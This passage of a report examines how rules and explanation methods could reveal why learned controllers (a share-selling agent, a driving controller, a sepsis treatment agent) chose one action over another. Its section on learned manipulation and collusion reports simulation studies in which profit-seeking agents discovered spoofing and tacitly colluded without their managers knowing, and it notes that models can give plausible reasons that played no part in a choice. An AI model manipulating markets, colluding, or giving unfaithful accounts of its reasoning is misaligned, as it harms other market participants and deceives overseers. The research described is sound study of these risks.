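| What would have changed its choice? | The same model, run again with altered data |
| What would equal slices have cost? | A simulation of the market's response |

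Even a complete log of the agent's estimates would not contain the figure the client wants, which is the cost of six equal slices. The €5,200 estimate for a first slice of 20,000 is based on the agent speeding up afterwards to make up for the slow start. By the agent's own method, six equal slices would cost €5,400, made up of €2,400 in lower prices and €3,000 in waiting charges. The agent never calculated that total because it chooses one slice at a time and does not compare whole schedules.

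The day's recorded prices are also not enough to determine what selling in equal slices would have cost, because they already reflect the agent's sales, and other traders might have reacted differently to a steadier seller. The supervisor has to assume in its simulation how those traders would have reacted, and the firm and the client may each prefer a different assumption.

The rules directly address one kind of rejected action, an order blocked by a limit. If the firm still wants to send the order, RTS 6 allows it to override the limit only temporarily, in exceptional circumstances and with approval from a designated person. An investigator can therefore ask for records of orders that the agent attempted and the controls blocked, but may find no record of orders that the agent considered and ranked second.

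If staff stop the agent and cancel its orders after twenty minutes, the client still holds 60,000 shares, and somebody has to decide how to sell them.

### Learned manipulation and collusion

Some of the clearest official concern about trading agents that learn has come from the Bank of England. In the 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned that neural networks trained to make profits could learn to amplify market shocks. In April 2025 the committee said AI models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also warned that models could collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it. The experimental evidence for these warnings comes from simulated markets.

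David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) examines spoofing, a form of manipulation in which traders mislead others about supply or demand by placing orders they plan to cancel. In a simulated market, an agent whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing by itself. When Byrd penalised behaviour that resembled spoofing, the agent stopped and remained profitable, though it earned less.

A list of the actions available to a trading agent would help show whether it could place misleading orders. The hypothetical agent can only choose how many shares to sell, so it cannot place a misleading buy order. An agent that could place and cancel orders on both sides of the market would need closer examination. The US ban on spoofing in futures markets refers to the intent to cancel an order, which is awkward to apply to software. Investigators could instead check whether the agent valued an order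 only because it expected to cancel it.

Collusion is harder to detect because each agent's orders may look normal. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated several Q-learning agents that traded on private information. The agents earned more than they should have under competition, without communicating or being told to cooperate. In some markets, they learned to trade cautiously and to punish aggressive trading, which they inferred from price movements. In others, they didn't punish each other, but aggressive trades had gone badly by chance during training, so the agents gave them low values and rarely tried them again.

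A supervisor who inspected one of these last agents would find that it avoided aggressive trading, the competitive action, because it had rated that action low. This explanation would be accurate, but the low rating came from a few unlucky trades. To discover that, she would have to check how often the agent had tried aggressive trading, and probably retrain it with more experimentation.

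## What vehicle, aircraft and machinery rules require of learned controllers

Like trading regulators, vehicle regulators have relied mostly on testing, records and company procedures rather than on explanations of individual decisions. The newest rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Both cover systems that do all the driving while they are switched on.

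### The legal status of the UN rules

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called No. 185 a draft and gave members six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth object. Otherwise it should take effect around the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet.

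GTR No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States and China. The June vote established the regulation, which changes no country's law by itself. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained the next step in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft. Each member should start the process of adopting some or all of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot.

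Some governments already have their own rules. The EU has approved fully automated vehicles under a 2022 regulation, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended in March 2026. China's delegate told a UN meeting in January that the country had based a national regulation on the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR) and added more detailed provisions. The meeting reports appear on *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a page of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

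### What a manufacturer has to show

The UN rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use.

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from early development until the vehicle is retired. Auditors check it periodically. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must describe the roads, speeds and weather the system can handle, identify the hazards, and show that no unreasonable risk remains.

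Evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers have to show that their simulations are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complains that the draft GTR even covers the qualifications of the people who run them. These rules could also help accident investigators, because a simulation that engineers have already checked against real driving will give more reliable results about what would have happened with a different manoeuvre.

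Once vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must monitor them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has studied measurements that could give earlier warning, using recordings that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the results, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a measurement could show a regulator that a fleet drives too close to other vehicles, even if the regulator doesn't know why its controller does so.

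The rules also set general standards of behaviour, such as requiring an automated system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The American consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation disagree about much else in the draft GTR, but both object that it does not establish how to measure this. Draft UN guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the standard.

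The UN rules list alternatives most clearly for emergency stops. When the system can no longer drive safely, it must stop the vehicle in a way that reduces the risk, and its documentation covers the possible end states. In September 2026 Canada proposed giving examples (stopped in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot) and requiring the system to select among them. But the group drafting the guidance had removed text about the choice of stopping place in July. It postponed the question of what to do when a car stops somewhere that contributes to a collision.

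### A car that brakes when it could have swerved

In a hypothetical case, a learned controller is driving a car at 54 km/h when a cyclist falls into its lane 17 metres ahead. The car reacts within a fifth of a second and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. By then it has only 14 metres left and needs about 16 to stop, so it hits the cyclist at 19 km/h and breaks her leg. A simple calculation suggests that the car could just have missed her by swerving into the oncoming lane.

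A parked van hid part of a lane. For each of two possible manoeuvres, the controller multiplied the chance of a collision by the harm it would do, then chose the manoeuvre with the lower score.

| Manoeuvre | Predicted collision | Chance | Harm score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | With the cyclist, at 19 km/h | 100% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Swerve | Head-on, with a vehicle behind the van | 15% | 20 | 3.0 |

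If the controller had put the chance of a head-on collision below 10 per cent, it would have swerved.

An investigator applying the UN rules to this accident has to consider the swerve. The draft GTR that Sidley analysed prohibits the system from causing a collision, and requires it to aim to reduce the severity "when a collision cannot be avoided". The car greatly reduced the severity, since at 19 km/h it had only 13 per cent of its original kinetic energy. But that is enough only if no safe manoeuvre would have avoided the cyclist.

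### What the car records

Both UN texts require a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-related data in a standard format. Manufacturers must also supply the information needed to interpret the data. According to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British research organisation TRL, the data help investigators determine whether the system or a person was driving, whether the system followed the correct procedure, and how it used its brakes, lights and signals.

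Under an amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the recorder must also store images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the cyclist's accident, these images could be the best evidence of whether swerving would have been safe. If no oncoming vehicle appears in the seconds after the impact, it probably would have been. But the controller could not see behind the van when it had to choose, so the images do not show that it chose badly on the information it had.

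Neither TRL's account nor the summaries of the UN texts mention manoeuvres that the system evaluated and rejected, or why it chose the one it performed. The swerve and its score of 3.0 would therefore probably not appear in the mandatory record, though the manufacturer's own logs might include them.

Industry guidance on crash data has a similar focus. SAE International's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends collecting 39 data items that help establish what the system "saw" and "did". SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that without a human driver, the system could be the only first-hand source of information about a collision. A human driver could also say whether she had considered swerving, which a record of what the system "saw" and "did" would not show.

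Recording the alternatives would take fairly little storage for a controller like this one, which scores each manoeuvre, because a few numbers take up far less space than 14 seconds of images. The main difficulty is writing a rule that also works for systems built differently, some of which never produce a list of manoeuvres.

### When one model does all the driving

Many automated cars divide driving between separate programs. One might identify a cyclist, another might propose paths, and a third might choose between them. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions. If that model outputs only one path, engineers may find no rejected alternatives in it to record, such as a swerve.

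In October 2026 Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider whether these systems need their own provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Japanese paper credits end-to-end systems with responding flexibly to traffic and needing less detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to introduce. But it also lists three concerns, and all of them would affect the investigation of the cyclist's accident:

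- People have little view of how the model reaches its decisions, so they might not learn whether it had noticed the oncoming lane at all.
- Its behaviour can be hard to reproduce. If the same model brakes in one rerun of the recorded data and swerves in the next, the reruns cannot establish why it braked on the day.
- Investigators may be unable to find the root cause. They could not easily tell whether the model misjudged the distance to the cyclist or had learned to avoid oncoming lanes.

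Japan did not propose a specific requirement. It suggested identifying the issues, discussing them, and then amending the rules if necessary.

The Netherlands proposed a different idea three weeks later, in the UN forum's separate working group on AI. The proposal would require developers to have an AI management system covering their data, training, testing, model changes and monitoring. This would regulate how a company works instead of setting technical requirements for the model. One advantage listed in the Dutch presentation is that authorities would not need special AI tests for each product or have to approve every model update again.

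The Dutch proposal addresses a weakness in how approval authorities audit AI development. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) records that the UN forum set up its AI group after hearing that these authorities had no frame of reference for such audits. An authority that can inspect a company's training data and change procedures may find faults that it would never discover by driving the car. But an investigator looking into a particular accident could confirm that the company followed every procedure and still not know why the car braked.

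The two proposals are compatible, and the UN could adopt both or neither. Japan's may be harder to turn into law, because the mandate for the next round of drafting requires proposals to be technology-neutral, and a duty that applied only to end-to-end systems would not fit easily. A duty to reproduce any system's decision from recorded data would be neutral in its wording, though end-to-end developers might find it the hardest to meet. Final drafts are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, with intermediate ones expected a year earlier.

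A carmaker may also be unable to explain a model it bought from another company. The UK has raised the possibility of approving driving systems separately from the cars that use them. This could avoid repeated assessments, but according to the British paper, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft from the UN's AI group that lists poor documentation and traceability among the risks of using AI in vehicle safety systems. A GlobalAutoRegs account of the group's work names reinforcement learning as one of the main approaches to AI, but says that regulated safety systems do not keep learning while in use. Because retraining creates a new version, which engineers must validate and reassess before they install it, an investigator needs the version that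 was driving at the time of the incident.

### The American position

The United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems when Sidley published its analysis in March 2026. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules, although the text might influence American regulators.

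NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments, due by 31 July 2027, on possible chapters including safety cases, testing, remote assistance and data recording. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand the agency's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

For now, federal information about accidents comes mainly from a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting these reports in a shorter form, which it said would focus on critical safety information. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include whether the system was driving in conditions it was not designed for, whether it failed or asked for help, and how many miles the fleet had driven. These details would give context to the cyclist's accident, but even the longer report would not include the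 swerve.

The cyclist might learn more by suing. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which could include the manufacturer's internal logs and simulations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that safety cases, incident reports and recorded data would provide extensive evidence for such lawsuits, and asked for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. The carmakers' concern is reasonable, since a company that expects its safety analysis to be used against it has a reason to write less down. But the same protection could deprive an injured person of the only record of what the car might have done instead.

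Consumer Reports and the carmakers also disagree about who should check safety cases. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". The Alliance accepts that an independent view can help, but wants companies to be allowed to use reviewers from a separate part of their own organisation.

### Four voluntary standards

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It requires developers to support their claims with arguments and evidence, lists many hazards for them to consider, and calls for an independent assessment. It does not set a minimum driving score. A developer following it should have considered whether the car can judge an oncoming lane that it cannot fully see, but does not have to explain each decision the car makes.

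ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as low sun in a camera, that make a system behave dangerously even though it is working as designed. They try to reduce the number of known dangerous situations and discover unknown ones. In the cyclist's case, the parked van might be a triggering condition. Repeating the scene without the van would test whether it affected the system's choice, so this standard comes closer than UL 4600 to showing what would have changed that choice. But engineers normally run such tests during development, on types of situation, so an investigator would have to repeat them for the actual accident.

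ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts vehicle safety engineering to AI. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to train and test them, and the argument that they are safe enough. This could help an investigator find out where the 15 per cent estimate came from. If the training data included few roads with parked vans, the estimate deserves little trust.

IEEE 7001, published in 2022, is the only one of the four that is mainly about transparency. It defines levels from 0 (none) to 5 for different groups of people, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, level 3 involves a short explanation of what the system has just done, and level 4 also lets them ask what it would do in a given situation. The higher levels for accident investigators involve a log of the system's decisions and the reasons for them. The cyclist's lawyer would learn from a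 reason such as "the oncoming lane was partly hidden" that the controller had considered a swerve.

IEEE 7001 does not set the level a product must reach. A manufacturer could choose level 1 for investigators and still describe its product accurately under the standard. A regulator or large customer could make the standard much more useful by requiring a specific level. The regulator or customer would also have to check that the logged reasons were the real ones, because a driving model can generate a plausible reason that had no part in its choice.

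### Aircraft and machinery

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out what it expects of explanations in more detail than the vehicle regulators have. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people and systems that team up with them. It distinguishes the explanations that a pilot or air traffic controller needs while working from those that engineers and investigators need before or afterwards. Explanations for pilots should be understandable, relevant, suitably detailed and well timed.

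EASA's guidance includes an objective that systems sharing decisions with people should be able, in complex situations, to identify when a strategy is not the best one, propose and justify a better one, and respond if the human rejects the proposal. Such a system could explain to a pilot who had chosen one diversion airport why it recommended another, which is a contrastive explanation in Lipton and Miller's sense.

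The 2024 guidance leaves reinforcement learning for a later edition, so these expectations do not yet directly cover the agents for which they might matter most. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that build on the guidance, as part of its work on fitting the AI Act's principles into aviation law.

An explanation can help a pilot who has ten minutes to choose an airport, but it would not have helped anyone in the car, which reached the cyclist in less than two seconds. For systems that fast, the part of the guidance that still applies is the explanation for investigators and the recorded data it depends on.

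The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers equipment such as factory robots but not ordinary road cars. It has special rules for the control systems of machines that have "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its control system must also make it possible to record data on the "safety-related decision-making process" of its safety software.

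The phrase "decision-making process" could cover actions the controller rejected. If a factory robot stopped suddenly and injured a worker behind it, the process would arguably include the option of slowing gradually. A manufacturer could reply that a record of the sensor readings and the stop command is enough, and the regulation does not list what the data must contain.

It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a policy that engineers train once and then freeze. The word suggests a system that changes by itself in use, but the regulation also mentions machine learning when it lists safety components that need outside assessment. A narrow reading would exclude most learned controllers, since engineers usually freeze them before release.

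Manufacturers must ensure that the decision data are kept for one year, solely to prove to a national authority that the machine meets the regulation. These provisions give an injured worker no right to see the data. The log of software versions is kept for five years, so an authority investigating two years after an accident could learn which version was running but might have no data on its decisions.

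### What an investigator could learn about the swerve

The aviation and machinery rules would not apply to the cyclist's accident, but it is useful to compare what they would provide if they did.

| Rules or standard | Options | Ranking | Consequences | What would have changed the choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Probably not | Probably not | Images may show whether the other lane was clear | No | Safety case, tests and incident reports |
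| US crash reporting | No | No | No | No | Basic facts about the crash |
| UL 4600 | In general, through the design | No | Hazards in general | No | Safety case and independent assessment |
| ISO 21448 | No | No | Dangerous situations in general | Triggering conditions in general | Scenario tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No | No | No | Training data and tests of the AI |
| IEEE 7001, highest level for investigators | Perhaps, in the logged reasons | Perhaps, in the same way | No | No | Log of inputs and decisions |
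| EASA guidance | Perhaps, for shared decisions | Perhaps, for shared decisions | Perhaps, as part of an argument | No | Recorded data and test results |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Perhaps, in the decision data | Perhaps, in the decision data | No | No | One year of decision data |

All of these sources provide some evidence, but most of it concerns the system in general. An investigator trying to learn what would have made the car swerve would do best to obtain the exact software version and the sensor data it received. She could then remove the van from the recorded scene and rerun the controller. The images that the UN rules require may not be enough, because a controller can also use radar, laser measurements and its own memory of the previous few seconds.

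Whether the swerve would have worked is a separate question. A reconstruction would have to account for the road's grip, the time the car takes to change direction, and how other people would have reacted. The cyclist, for example, might have rolled towards the oncoming lane, where the swerve would have taken the car.

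## Comparing actions by their estimated value

Few of the rules for vehicles, aircraft and machinery clearly require a record of how a controller ranked its possible actions. But many controllers produce a ranking because they estimate a value for every action and choose the one with the highest value. For the invented sepsis patient, the agent estimated values of 0.71 for the low dose of vasopressor, 0.70 for the high dose and 0.66 for fluids alone.

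This list accurately reports the choice, but it does not show why the low dose scored highest. The difference in value is also hard to interpret. The 0.01 between the two doses equals one percentage point of survival only because the designers gave survival a weight of 1. If they multiplied every reward by 100, the difference would become 1 and the agent would make the same choices. A small difference can also mean that the agent expects to correct a poor choice at the next step, as the share-selling agent did after a slow first slice.

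### Splitting a value into reasons

Designers often build a reward by adding several components together and then give the agent only the total. In treatment, according to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), rewards encode multiple short- and long-term outcomes. Reward decomposition keeps the components separate. The agent learns one action value for each, and they add up to the whole:

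Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Other researchers had split rewards into components to speed up training. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) used the components to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. For each component, they subtract the second action's value from the first's. A positive difference is a reason for the agent's choice, and a negative one is a reason against it.

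| Component | Low dose | High dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Drug injury | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Fluid overload | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.71 | 0.70 | +0.01 |

A doctor can easily read three differences, but some agents have more than ten reward components. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which starts with the smallest set of favourable reasons that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. Here the reasons against the low dose total 0.05. Drug injury contributes 0.06 in its favour, so the smallest set contains only that term.

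The explanation also includes just enough unfavourable reasons to show that every favourable one was necessary. To find them, the method removes the smallest favourable reason from the set and looks for the fewest unfavourable reasons that outweigh what remains. In the sepsis case nothing remains, so one unfavourable reason is enough, and the method picks the larger, fluid overload. The doctor would learn that the agent chose the low dose to avoid drug injury, despite the extra fluid, but not that it expected better survival on the high dose, which the patient's daughter would probably most want to know. With only three components, it would be better to show the doctor the whole table.

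The table also gives her something specific to dispute. If she thinks the designers exaggerated the harm of drug injury, she can work out that cutting its weight by more than a sixth would rank the high dose first. This assumes that the agent's later decisions stay the same, but an agent retrained with the new weight might treat the patient differently afterwards, which could change how large the cut needs to be.

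Judging weights is difficult, though. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a user study in which participants tried to pick reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. Those who saw only the reward functions succeeded 65 per cent of the time on average, and 55 per cent of them did no better than chance. Average success rose to 93 per cent when participants also saw a score for how well each function was aligned with the intended behaviour. A doctor who disagrees with a weight may therefore need help to see what effect a different one would have.

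### Training the parts correctly

The component values are useful as predictions only if they are all based on the same future course of action. An earlier training method, HRA, does not ensure this, because it trains each component as if every later action would serve that component alone. In a sepsis agent, the survival estimate would be based on later treatment that maximises survival, while the fluid estimate would be based on later treatment that avoids fluid, and there may be no single course of treatment that does both.

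In a small grid game studied by Juozapaitis and colleagues, an agent trained with HRA stood directly below some treasure and kept walking into a wall. Collecting the treasure would have ended the game. The agent estimated the value of hitting the wall separately for each reward, for gold as if it would fetch gold later and for treasure as if it would collect the treasure later, so hitting the wall appeared to earn both.

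Their own method first finds the action with the highest total value in the next state, a⁺, and then uses that action to update every component c:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

The researchers prove that the components converge to the correct values if the agent stores a separate entry for every state and action and keeps trying them all. The proof does not cover neural networks, but a simple network trained this way had almost no error in the grid game, where they could calculate the true values.

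Separate values can also expose a badly designed reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, and expected its choices near the ground to depend mainly on avoiding a crash. Instead, they depended almost entirely on rewards for moving slowly and getting closer to the landing pad. These were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. A sepsis agent with a bonus for restoring normal blood pressure might similarly choose doses mainly to earn that bonus, and a doctor could spot this in the component values.

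*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out that designers have to plan for reward decomposition when they build the agent and its reward. Decomposition is also of little use for an agent whose only reward is survival. *TalkToAgent* (2025) makes part of the work easier by using a language model to rewrite a controller's reward code as named components, although someone still has to estimate the future value of each one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method to show when the agent expects each reward. A doctor could then see whether the agent predicted injury from a drug within hours or days.

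### Whether the reasons help people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large user study, which had mixed results. In the study, 124 people without AI training watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. They saw either bars showing the value of each reward component, maps of the agent's attention, both, or neither. People who saw the bars, with or without maps, later described the agent's reasoning significantly better than people who did not. But of the four groups, only the one with both bars and maps did significantly better than the one with neither.

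Nobody got better at predicting the agent's next move. At one decision, everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong. People given both kinds of explanation ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The bars did help some people find a fault in the agent. Its value estimates included the risk of hitting its own side, even for attacks on enemies, because it had learned them while making random exploratory moves, which it stopped making after training. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. This suggests that the bars may be more useful for auditing an agent than for predicting what it will do.

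*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could tell what different agents cared about most. Some participants saw bars showing how much each type of reward contributed to an action's estimated value. The bars improved accuracy in both experiments, one with 127 people on simulated highway driving and the other with 159 on the video game Pacman. Preferences of similar strength were still hard to identify. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. When people saw a random selection of this agent's situations, 44 per cent of their answers about it were correct with the bars and 18 per cent without. When the researchers chose the situations where the agent's action mattered most, these figures rose to 55 and 26 per cent.

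Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA. The bars faithfully showed the values the agents added up to choose actions, but those values may have been poor predictions of the rewards the agents later collected.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) reports two further experiments, with 115 and 49 people. With only the bars, participants correctly identified 45 and 48 per cent of an agent's preferences. Adding videos of what followed the chosen action and the second-best one raised these figures to 64 and 63 per cent. Yet 53 per cent of the people who tried all the formats ranked the combination last, so a hospital that chose a format by staff preference could pick a less effective one.

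All of these participants judged how an agent behaves in a game or simulation. The studies did not test whether the bars help a doctor decide whether to accept a recommendation for an individual patient.

### Returning every action that is close enough

Sepsis researchers often reward only survival, because it is a clear goal and easy to measure. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) argue that this makes many treatments look nearly equivalent even though they differ in side effects, cost or how well they match what the patient wants. They propose a set-valued policy, which returns every action whose estimated value is close enough to the best and lets the doctor or patient choose. Software that does this also fits the FDA's preference for lists of options.

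The simplest version keeps only the actions whose estimated value meets a cut-off. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the cut-off for the invented patient is 0.95 × 0.71 = 0.6745, so both vasopressor doses stay on the list. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, it falls to 0.639, and treatment with fluids alone also qualifies. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore decides whether the doctor sees the fluids-only option.

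Tang and colleagues show that this cut-off can break its own promise. It assumes that the best action will follow at every later step, whereas the doctor may choose any action on each later list. If she gives up 5 per cent of the remaining value at each of six decisions, the total loss can exceed a quarter. Their definition therefore applies the tolerance to the worst case. If V*(s) is the best value achievable from state s, and V^π(s) is the value when someone always picks the worst action that the set-valued policy π allows, then a policy with tolerance ζ (zeta) must satisfy

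V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s) for every state s.

Under this definition, the high dose is certain to stay on the 5 per cent list only if the worst permitted later choices would lower its value by no more than 0.0255, from 0.70 to the threshold. The table cannot show this, because its values are based on the agent's own later choices.

To learn such a policy, Tang and colleagues change the Q-learning update so that it uses the lowest value on the next state's list instead of the highest value of any action in that state. They prove that this works when no state can recur and no reward is negative. Outside those conditions, a suitable policy may not exist.

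They then tested the method on the records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose for each four-hour period. At a tolerance of 5 per cent, half of the patient states had more than one recommended action. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. Two methods of estimating performance gave the set-valued policy scores of 84.3 and 89.7, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the policy that always recommended one action. The actual treatment scored 73.1, but the two policies' scores are estimates from old records, not trial results.

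Most of the near-equivalent treatments were similar doses, but the method also treated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients were so ill that the outcome would have been similar either way. Alternatively, doctors may have reserved the highest doses for patients who were sicker than the records showed. A doctor who saw "maximum treatment" and "no treatment" on the same list would need to know which explanation was right.

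A percentage tolerance also depends on where the designers set zero on the scoring scale. For a patient whose best treatment offers a 60 per cent chance of survival, a 5 per cent tolerance admits treatments with at least a 57 per cent chance if survival scores 1 and death scores 0. If survival scores +100 and death −100, the best treatment is worth 20 and the threshold is 19, which corresponds to a 59.5 per cent chance. The second scale could therefore admit far fewer treatments, even though the medical predictions are identical. On that scale, the best value is also negative when the best chance of survival is below 50 per cent. The definition then no longer works, so Tang and colleagues use ordinary Q-learning updates instead. Expressing the tolerance in percentage points of survival would avoid both problems and be easier for a doctor to judge.

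*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns several treatments when the data cannot statistically distinguish their outcomes. The paper also models how a clinician would choose from the list, since doctors will not always pick the worst option on it.

### Missing and unreliable values

*Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes policy-gradient methods in a review of healthcare applications. Agents trained with these methods learn a policy directly, so they have no action values to show. Some related agents also estimate the value of the current situation, but not of each possible action. Engineers could train a second model to estimate the missing values, but its ranking of actions would not faithfully explain the agent's choices, because the agent never used it. The problem is less common in medicine, where *Pragmatic Policy Development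 via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that most earlier studies used methods based on Q-learning.

Estimated values are least reliable for actions that were rarely tried. An agent in a game can try bad moves to learn their value, but nobody can give patients bad doses to learn theirs. Tang and colleagues removed any treatment that appeared fewer than five times in the training data for a given state, which avoids showing an unreliable number but also hides the option. Another approach keeps the agent close to what clinicians normally do. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this reduced the overestimation of values for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, although the agent still chose higher doses more often than clinicians did.

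A controller that sets a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle or the rate of a drug pump, has too many possible actions to list. The second-best action after 10.0 millilitres an hour might be 10.1, which would not be useful for a doctor to know. Designers can divide the range into steps and rank those, but the ranking then doesn't compare doses within a step. Tang and colleagues divided fluid doses this way, and their top step included everything above two litres.

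Some actions are missing because of a mask, a rule that removes them before the agent chooses. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) defines a mask as a function that gives each action in each state a 1 if the agent may take it and a 0 if not. If the agent assigns probabilities to actions, programmers can apply the mask by replacing a forbidden action's score with a number such as minus ten billion, which reduces the action's probability to practically zero. *Optimizing Navigation And Chemical Application in Precision Agriculture With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the training signal for that score also becomes zero, so the agent learns nothing about how the action would have turned out in that state.

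*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a safety layer that masks unsafe lane changes, removing them before the agent chooses, and hands over to adaptive cruise control if no safe action remains. When the layer has removed a lane change, the agent's estimated values cannot explain why the car stayed in its lane. Masks can also enforce human rules of thumb, which are more open to dispute than physical limits. For example, a hospital might mask high vasopressor doses for patients over 80. A doctor who saw only the remaining treatments would not know there was a rule to challenge.

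Like masks, set-valued policies remove options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) explains that masks help an algorithm earn more reward, whereas the sets it studies are meant to help people do so.

When designers cannot work out a mask in advance, they usually penalise forbidden actions through the reward instead. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) criticises this because it mixes a fixed fact, whether an action is allowed, with a reward that varies by chance. The penalty also makes explanations misleading, because a forbidden dose with a value of −5 looks like a dose predicted to harm the patient. Keeping the penalty as a separate reward component would show the difference. With masks, designers can show it by logging each removed action and the rule that removed it.

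## Comparing actions by their predicted consequences

Designers can split an action value into survival, drug injury and fluid overload, but each part is still a total of expected future rewards and doesn't show the events behind it. The daughter of the invented sepsis patient may want to know what the agent predicted would happen to her mother on the high dose. Several methods are meant to answer this by predicting what would follow the chosen action and an alternative.

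### Simulating the user's own plan

People who question a decision often have a whole plan in mind, not a single action. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, describe an agent that crosses a small grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. Their method answers in four steps:

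1. *Turn the question into a policy.* The program adds a bonus to the agent's action values wherever the user's plan calls for a particular action: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). Here Q_t stands for the agent's own values, Q_I for the bonuses and Q_f for the values that guide the alternative policy.
2. *Simulate both policies.* A model of the environment predicts the next state after each action. The program starts both policies from the same state and runs them for a set number of steps.
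3. *Translate the results.* Classifiers convert coordinates and other raw data into descriptions such as "next to a trap". Designers mark each outcome as good or bad.
4. *Compare.* The program reports the outcomes that occur under the agent's policy but not under the user's, or all the differences in both directions.

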